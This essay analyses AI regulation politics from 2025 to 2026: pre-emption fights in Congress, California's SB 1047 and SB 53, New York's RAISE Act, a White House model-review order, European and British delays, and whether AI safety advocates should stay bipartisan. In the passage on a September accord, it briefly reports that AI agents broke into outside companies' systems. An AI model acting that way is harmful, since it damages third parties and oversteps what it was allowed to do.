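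Blackburn's reversal has some features of outbidding. She took a harder position shortly after accepting a softer one, and senators from both parties were competing to sound tough on large technology companies. But she also had a reason to oppose the ban regardless of what her rivals did, since it could have stopped Tennessee from enforcing its laws on deepfakes and on AI in education, according to Route Fifty. The governors and attorneys general who opposed the ban were likewise defending their own states' powers.

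The Senate was less united than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once the compromise had failed, because there was little point in defending it. Cantwell also said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that she hoped the parties would now write a national law together.

Republican leaders tried again in December 2025 to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill, but gave up after members of both parties objected. After these two failures in Congress, Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December. He had changed the method but was not asking for more than before.

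In 2026, supporters of pre-emption offered more in exchange for it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also create federal requirements for developers of frontier models, the most advanced models (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The sponsors revised the draft over seven weeks and introduced part of it in July as the FRONTIER Act. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of talks between Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

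| Proposal | Limit on state laws | Federal rules in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee text, June 2025 | Ten years | None |
| Cruz and Blackburn's compromise, June 2025 | Five years, with exemptions | None |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Three years | Requirements for developers of frontier models |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Only on the catastrophic risks that the Act covers | Published safety plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents |
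| Senate talks, September 2026 | Would override state laws, but no text published | A duty to design against catastrophe, and government power to block unsafe models |

One reason for the change between June and July 2026 is that critics said what would satisfy them. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft because its pre-emption clause reached too far, but offered to work with the sponsors. After the sponsors narrowed the clause, the group endorsed the bill. This account comes from *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, published by Lori Trahan's office, which has an interest in presenting the process as a success. But Nat Purser of AVERI, another early critic, also welcomed the narrower pre-emption and stronger audits, according to the website Capitol Releases.

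New models are a better explanation for the longer trend. In 2025 Cruz wanted to suspend state laws without replacing them with federal ones. By September 2026 he was discussing whether the government should be able to stop a company from releasing a model, and he said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats. In the meantime, AI had become much more capable, and both houses had learned that pre-emption alone would not pass.

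### California's veto and its second law

Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, wrote the first of these state bills, SB 1047. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

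OpenAI, Google, Meta and Marc Andreessen's investment firm opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Opponents predicted that AI companies would leave California. Some investors said developers could go to prison, but the clause they meant concerned perjury, which requires knowingly lying. Wiener removed that clause and a proposed state agency in August 2024, partly in response to Anthropic's suggestions, and the legislature passed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

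Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Taken literally, this is a reason to want a broader law. But SB 53, the bill by Wiener that Newsom signed exactly a year later, also focused on the largest developers. The difference in severity between the bills therefore probably explains his choices better than the veto message does. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It has no shutdown or annual audit requirement, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation.

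Even the weaker bill, SB 53, lost provisions before it was final. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes significant changes made at the urging of powerful AI developers. The expert panel that Newsom appointed after the veto also influenced the final text, and its 2025 report favoured transparency.

The two bills fit Romer and Rosenthal's model reasonably well, since the first went further than Newsom would accept and the second did not. Strong claims that regulation would drive companies away may have reduced how much regulation he would accept. But the companies and investors who made those claims all wanted him to veto the first bill. There is no sign that they exaggerated to outdo one another, so this looks like over-opposing without outbidding.

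The defeat was also partly temporary. In September 2026 Newsom signed bills that included independent audits, an idea he had rejected as part of SB 1047. By then AI was far more capable and he was a possible presidential candidate, so either the technology or his ambitions could explain the change.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened in December to veto the bill unless legislators replaced its whole text with her proposal, which copied SB 53 almost word for word. New York governors often agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it soon afterwards.

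Legislators would not accept such a weak version, and City & State (2025) describes an initial stalemate. Legislators then won back some of their provisions. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, and the Senate passed the agreed amendments by 58 votes to 1 in January, according to AI Law Wiki. Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027.

| Provision | New York bill, June 2025 | California's SB 53 | Final New York law |
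|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a serious safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days in most cases | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Size of company with the heaviest duties | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue |

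Lawyers disagreed about how much of their bill the legislators had saved. An article in the New York Law Journal (2025) found that the law did not go substantively further than California's, while MultiState thought the compromise had preserved several important provisions. Both views are defensible, because the legislators kept the faster reporting, which could matter in an emergency, but lost the bill's strongest part, the ban on releasing dangerous models.

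Lobbying explains most of the reduction. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists argued for matching state laws so that companies would know what to expect. This extended developers' success in California to New York, because Hochul started from the text they had helped to weaken. Matching laws also undercut the industry's complaint about a patchwork of conflicting state rules. Leading the Future had begun attacking the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, a month earlier, but there is no evidence that this changed Hochul's position.

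Hochul's publicity comes closer to outbidding than the law does. She wrote that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI" and that she did. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that she signed soon after Trump's order against state AI laws, which gave a Democratic governor an obvious rival. But she had just insisted on a weaker law. The competition may have made her more willing to sign some version, but it didn't make her ask for a stronger one. She later also offered less on data centres than the legislature had passed.

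### The White House order on advanced models

The Trump administration had promised to remove obstacles to AI development, so its interest in reviewing new models was a sharp change. The main cause was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. Anthropic limited the model's release in April 2026 for this reason, and the announcement alarmed officials in Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

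*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said officials had been preparing a security framework before Mythos appeared. But that framework concerned AI used by federal, state and local governments. Reviewing every advanced model before release was a larger step, and Mythos remains the best explanation for it.

Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, made the most ambitious public proposal. On 6 May he said new models should be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). (The Food and Drug Administration, FDA, approves medicines.) Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

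Later that month, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, signed an open letter organised by Humans First that asked the president to test and approve powerful models (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). They asked for roughly what Hassett had already suggested, so they did not outbid him.

The draft order was much milder than either proposal. It would have let companies voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 90 days before release. Even so, Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, hours before it was due, after Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spoke to him. He said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes one source as saying the order was "just something doomers wanted".

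Sacks had reportedly indicated a few days earlier that he would not oppose the plan. He then warned Trump that voluntary review would work like a licence and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Compulsory review was a plausible concern, since senators were discussing a power to block models by September. The comparison to a licence was harder to defend, because the major developers already submitted models to the Commerce Department for testing without needing its permission to release them.

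Lobbying is enough to explain the cancellation. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg wanted the same thing from the same person, but nothing suggests that one hardened his position to outdo another. Opposition to all AI regulation doesn't explain Musk's part, because in 2024 he publicly supported SB 1047, a far stricter measure. Like Zuckerberg, he owned a company that the order would have affected.

The order survived because officials and companies kept working on it. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that their models would only become more powerful, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who favoured giving the government an early look at new models, met Trump and Sacks on 1 June. Trump signed the order the next day.

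The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets companies give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. It also rules out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing both the shorter period and the voluntary terms. But CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* points out that the earlier draft was already voluntary. The clearest effect of the late opposition was therefore to cut the access period by two-thirds.

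The order may have changed little in practice, because companies were already sharing models. The government had also acted more forcefully without it. Kahn reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, which was close to a licensing decision about a single model.

The Decoder reported that when the order came out, OpenAI called for binding national rules and mandatory testing, while Anthropic only praised it. OpenAI may have been trying to look more responsible than its rival, but its demand did not affect the order's text.

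In September, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies, including Musk and Zuckerberg, signed another voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, independent auditors and board committees to review the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. He signed it five weeks before the midterms, so he had both the incidents and the election as reasons to act.

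### Delay in Europe and Britain

Rules on AI can also be weakened or delayed where politics works differently. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, and the proposal would delay them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The Commission said the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Many European companies had also asked for a delay.

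The European Parliament has many parties, including opponents of European integration on both the left and the right, so it resembles Sartori's polarised pluralism more than Congress does. But the Commission proposed the delay, and its members do not run for election to their posts. Missing standards and business lobbying are enough to explain the delay without outbidding between parties.

In its 2024 manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. It then won a large majority in the House of Commons, so no opposition party could have defeated a bill there. More than two years later, the government had not introduced one. Ministers reportedly wanted to stay close to the Trump administration on AI, and a dispute over copyright complicated their plans.

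Labour's promise was modest, as Sartori would have expected from a party about to govern, but it had no deadline. The party could therefore postpone it without openly breaking it. Neither the British nor the European delay involved American-style primaries or super PACs, which suggests that lobbying and fear of falling behind other countries can hold back AI rules by themselves.

### Verdicts on the four cases

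Over-promising had the most effect on people who already agreed. In 2025, supporters of pre-emption argued that the United States needed a single policy to beat China, but Congress rejected the ban twice. A similar argument helped to stop an order in May 2026, when the audience was a president who disliked regulation. Promises of cures and abundance are even harder to connect with a particular decision, since none of the four measures depended on whether AI would deliver them.

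Exaggerated opposition was more effective, mainly at blocking or weakening measures. People who thought any rule would harm innovation helped delay California's law and shorten the federal review period. People who would accept only a ban have won nothing comparable in federal law. Public Knowledge had more success by opposing one clause and explaining how to fix it.

| Case | First demand | Result | Who moved | Best rival explanation | Verdict |
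|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | Two failures in Congress, then an order that cannot repeal state laws | Blackburn in 2025; Cruz and the House sponsors in 2026 | States defending their powers, then more capable models | Over-opposing helped to block the ban; Blackburn's reversal is a possible outbid |
| SB 1047 and SB 53 | Audits, a shutdown requirement and liability for disasters | A veto, then a narrower law on transparency | Wiener | Lobbying, and the experts' report | Over-opposing probably delayed and lowered the measure; no sign of outbidding |
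| RAISE Act | Large fines and a ban on releasing dangerous models | A law close to California's, with faster incident reports | Mostly the legislature; Hochul on reporting | Lobbying for matching state laws | Lobbying lowered the measure; any outbidding was in Hochul's publicity |
| Federal review of models | Proof of safety before release | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Trump, who cancelled one order and signed a weaker one | Mythos for the order, lobbying for its weakness | A new model raised the measure and over-opposing lowered it; outbidding unproven |

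## Whether AI safety advocates should avoid taking a party side

Now that the parties have begun to divide over AI, some AI safety advocates want to stay neutral and work with both. Others think neutrality is impossible, or that it deprives the movement of allies it needs. Both groups cite what happened to climate change in American politics.

### The argument for neutrality

The argument for neutrality has three premises:

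1. Strict and lasting rules on AI will need votes from both parties.
2. If an issue comes to belong to one party, the other party stops supplying votes.
3. Advocates' own words and alliances affect whether that happens.

If all three are true, advocates should court both parties and keep to a single cause. Asking governments to restrain powerful companies and negotiate treaties is unavoidably political, but advocates can stay out of public arguments about immigration or housing, which give people who disagree with them on those issues a reason to distrust their warnings about AI.

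The first premise is hard to dispute for the next two years. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Democrats will not have the two-thirds of both houses needed to override him. A president can act without Congress, but the next president can reverse those actions, as Trump did when he revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

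People from opposing parties have found some common ground. AI Law Wiki (2026) describes a May article in the New York Times by Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden's. They wrote that they "disagree on plenty" but called for tighter controls on chip exports and mandatory safety audits of the most advanced models. Neither was running for office, so agreeing was less risky for them than it would be for two candidates.

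The third premise is weaker, because advocates do not fully control their own reputation. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* points out that one internet search shows which side an advocate took on SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill. Moderation may not protect advocates either. Leicht's *The Devil You Know* notes that the White House adviser David Sacks repeatedly attacked AI safety advocates, although they are perhaps the least left-wing of the industry's critics.

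### Keeping the subject quiet

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht recommends that advocates go beyond neutrality and try to keep the details of safety policy out of public debate while legislators work on them. Once the public pays close attention to some aspect of AI, Leicht argues, policy depends more on the general political mood than on the merits of a proposal. Politicians also fit the subject to campaigns they were already running. Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of corporate power, began to advocate a pause, and Senator Josh Hawley, an opponent of large technology firms, began to criticize AI laboratories.

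A theory called Secret Congress supports the advice to avoid taking a party side. According to the newsletter Slow Boring, lawmaking on prominent issues depends on which party controls each chamber, and compromise is rare. Less prominent bills can pass with votes from both parties. For example, a bill on scientific research and semiconductor production won 68 votes in the Senate.

But bills may attract little attention because nobody powerful objects to them, in which case they would have passed anyway. Public attention also did not prevent the Senate from voting 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht answers that attention is good for blocking measures but bad for writing them. *The Flood* describes the alliance against the moratorium as almost impossibly broad, with much less agreement on what a law should contain.

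Whether quiet bargaining is better than a public campaign depends on how much harm a badly written law would do. Suppose a precise safety law is worth 10 points and quiet bargaining has a 20 per cent chance of producing one, so bargaining is worth 2 points. A public campaign raises the chance of some law to 50 per cent, but that law has only an even chance of being precise. If an imprecise law has no effect, the campaign is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points and is the better choice. If an imprecise law does 5 points of harm, the campaign is worth only 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25 points. The two strategies are equal when an imprecise law does 2 points of harm.

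Leicht thinks heavy-handed rules could do serious harm, for instance by leading companies to use their best models only internally, where the public has less influence over them. Someone who expects a catastrophe without regulation will consider almost any restriction better than none, and can therefore disagree with Leicht about tactics even if they agree about how Congress works.

Another objection, which Leicht admits is troubling, is that the public has less say in an issue if advocates keep it quiet. Leicht replies that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution during their term, after which voters can judge their record. This is a reasonable defence of letting legislators bargain in private, but a weaker one of spending money to keep a subject out of campaigns, because voters can't judge a record they haven't heard about.

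Secrecy can also create distrust. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) argues that the AI safety community tends to seek power, for example by raising large sums and placing people in government, and that outsiders resist this whatever the motive. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, recommends doing more to inform the public and to prevent power from becoming concentrated. Quiet bargaining could confirm the suspicions Ngo describes.

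By December 2026 it was probably too late to keep AI in general out of politics, since candidates had just campaigned on it across the country. The details of safety law may still receive little attention, so legislators could negotiate audit standards while arguing publicly about data centres.

### The argument for choosing allies

Opponents of neutrality argue that advocates can't prevent a party divide. If AI changes most of society, they say, parties will fight over it whatever advocates do. They also argue that the industry has already sided with the right, so people who want to restrain it will gather on the left. If AI safety advocates refuse to join them, they expect another movement to take the lead.

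The claim about the industry is only partly true. Much of the industry has embraced the Trump administration, but even Leading the Future supports candidates of both parties. Companies have reasons to court whichever party holds power, and from January that will include the Democrats in Congress.

Some advocates argue that AI safety needs allies. Transformer cites a survey in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named excessive insularity among the field's main mistakes. Alex McCoy of Humans First told the publication that AI safety "as a persuasive cause" will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins forces with groups that have power of their own. McCoy argued that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that whoever has organised will shape the result. An earlier forum post, *We are fighting a shared battle*, made a related appeal to the AI safety and AI ethics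 camps, arguing that the same few companies are the source of whatever harms they worry about.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht warns that a broad AI safety movement would escape its founders' control. But such a movement does not have to belong to one party. McCoy, for example, recruits on the left for a group whose chair is a conservative.

Some signs of the predicted rival have appeared. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) calls on "humanists" to take over leadership from effective altruists, who have supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Williams considers them too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Accusing an established group of betrayal is a common way to start outbidding it. But Williams objects to the group's ties to industry, which joining a party would not cut.

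### What divided Americans over climate change

Supporters of neutrality treat climate change as a warning. Campaigners appealed to a concern nearly everyone shares, the planet their children will inherit, and the issue still became partisan. In this account, fossil fuel companies paid to portray climate policy as a left-wing project, and activists made that easier by taking up other left-wing causes. Opponents of neutrality argue that if such a broad appeal could not prevent a party divide over climate change, careful wording will not prevent one over AI.

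Republican voters have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s, and research suggests that they were reacting partly to Democrats. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2021) combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 and compared them with messages about climate in the news. Scepticism among Republican voters rose after Democratic leaders spoke up more for climate science. Changes in opinion did not predict changes in the messages, which makes it less likely that politicians were simply following voters.

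Something else could still have caused both changes. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that members' attention to climate responded to news stories and outside events. An event that prompted Democrats to speak might also have prompted conservative commentators to attack them. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment. According to Big Think, they showed nearly 3,000 adults a statement of the scientific consensus with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat, and the results supported the backlash explanation.

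A comparison with evolution helps to rule out general distrust of science as the explanation for conservatives' doubts about climate change. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives' news consumption was perhaps the best predictor of their doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. If they were merely rejecting scientists, following the news should not have mattered so much more for climate change than for evolution.

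The Breakthrough Institute concludes that the usual story about climate denial leaves out how strongly politicians repel their opponents' supporters. It says even mainstream conservative outlets had a mixed record on climate, while Republicans heard many warnings from Democrats and liberals. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't clear the fossil fuel industry of blame, because companies can block a law by lobbying legislators without changing any voter's mind.

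The research supports the second premise of the argument for neutrality better than the third. The studies show that party leaders' messages can divide voters, but not that activists' opinions on other subjects made much difference. They also suggest making sure that Republican voters hear warnings from Republicans, which is a more specific remedy than silence.

### How AI differs from climate

Republican voters have already heard such warnings about AI from Hawley, Governor Ron DeSantis and Steve Bannon, which may help explain why there is no clear backlash yet. A backlash should have reduced conservatives' worry that AI could end humanity, but in YouGov's polls that worry stayed almost level. Republicans' lower concern in the October 2026 poll may be an early sign of a backlash, unless the question's wording explains it.

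Some people are trying to give AI safety the partisan label that climate change acquired. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes social media accounts that attacked AI safety advocates after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Some of the accounts called the warnings part of a paid campaign for left-wing or globalist agendas. Johnston, a critic of the industry, found that industry insiders and political groups were promoting these attacks, but acknowledges that many well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI. Since both sides are paying for publicity, the funding is little evidence of whose claims are true.

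garrison (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, is more optimistic in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*. garrison argues that a politician who adopts a popular policy gains support without harming the policy, and that Trump retreated on tariffs under fierce partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular. garrison therefore recommends that advocates fund groups on both the left and the right and make AI as prominent an issue as possible, since Trump is the person they most need to influence.

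The tariff example is a weak guide, because people notice higher prices without help from a politician. They can't observe the risk of losing control of AI that way, so they may rely more on party cues, as they did with climate. But garrison's advice to fund both sides fits the climate research well, since it would give voters in each party a messenger they trust.

Events in September 2026 do not fully support either side. Coxon's warning had drawn much attention to AI, which according to Secret Congress should have made compromise harder. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Five days later, Solender (2026) described in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* how Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on another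 joint bill. Between those two reports, however, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that consensus on federal regulation was almost unimaginable that year.

Attention to AI seems to have encouraged legislators to cooperate on proposals without bringing those proposals any closer to becoming law. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that AI bills were still waiting in committee.

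### When polarisation can be justified

Most of this dispute rests on the assumption that polarisation is bad. Rostbøll, in *Polarization and the Democratic System*, argues that whether it is bad depends on its kind, people's reasons for it and where it occurs. Rostbøll distinguishes the distance between people's opinions from intransigence, the refusal to accommodate opponents. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence but would vote for a law on audits as a first step is less of an obstacle to legislation than someone with moderate views on AI who refuses to support any bill from the other party.

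Clear disagreement also serves democracy, because voters need distinct alternatives. Sanders and Schneier made a similar point in March 2026 when they urged political leaders to take firmer stands on AI. If both parties gave the same vague assurances, voters would have no way to choose strict rules.

Rostbøll thinks even hostility towards opponents can be reasonable if they have violated democratic principles, for instance by excluding people from decisions. Residents would have grounds for anger if their town's officials approved a data centre in secret. Rostbøll concedes that few real cases may meet this standard and that nearly everyone in a bitter dispute believes they have good reasons. The argument is a reason to examine people's grievances before condemning their anger, but it does not show that either side's anger about AI is justified.

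Rostbøll also assigns different tasks to different parts of a democracy. The last column of the table applies them to AI.

| Where polarisation occurs | What this part of democracy is for | What would be acceptable in disputes over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society | Discovering problems, protesting and forming opinions | A one-sided demand for a pause, without a draft law |
| Election campaigns | Offering voters a choice | Candidates who stress their differences over regulation |
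| Legislatures | Negotiating and making decisions | Firm disagreement, combined with willingness to compromise |

Protest, campaigning and lawmaking all require a minimum of respect, which rules out violence and treating opponents as enemies to destroy. Beyond that, protesters do not need to behave like legislators. In Rostbøll's account, problems start when the habits of protest and campaigning come to dominate lawmaking. This weakens the case for asking the whole AI safety movement to adopt one tone. PauseAI can march for a halt while another group helps Republicans and Democrats write a bill, as long as the legislators can accept less than the marchers want.

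### Which strategy restrains outbidding

Advocates can also choose a strategy by asking whether it gives politicians a reason to keep raising their demands. Advocates can influence two of the conditions drawn from ethnic politics, namely whether rivals gain from sharing power and whether politicians risk little by making promises.

| Strategy | Credit for a new law | Whether voters can check promises | Main danger |
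|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet bargaining | Shared, but few voters notice | Poorly, unless the terms become public | Distrust, or an industry that refuses to compromise |
| Open work with both parties | Shared | Well, if candidates endorse a specific text | Slow progress, and a weak law |
| Alliance with one party | Goes to that party | Well, once it controls the government | The other party opposes or repeals the law |
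| Broad popular movement | Shared among many groups | Poorly, if the groups' demands differ | Supporters agree on what to block but not on what to enact |

Working openly with both parties best meets these two conditions. A Republican and a Democrat who sponsor a bill together can both claim credit, so each loses something by denouncing it later. Specific terms also help, because anyone can check a senator's vote on annual independent audits but not a promise to "make AI safe". Public First already supports candidates in both parties, though its mixed results in November mostly followed the national swing to the Democrats.

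Avoiding a party side has a drawback if the risk is urgent, because the two parties may agree only on a law that is too weak. Advocates who fear extinction would then have restrained outbidding without reducing the danger much. They could still use public pressure to improve the terms. Leicht accepts a version of this, in which the prospect of populist anger gives companies a reason to compromise early.

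The forum post *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* proposes backing a candidate from either party who takes AI risk seriously. It argues that nearly every nominee will sound cautious about AI by the general election, so the real choice comes in the primaries. Commenters doubted that AI would decide many primary votes.

Outbidding is also most likely in primaries, so advocates who support whichever candidate sounds most alarmed will encourage larger and vaguer promises. They could reduce that risk by publishing one set of terms for both parties' candidates and supporting anyone who commits to it, without favoring candidates who call for more.
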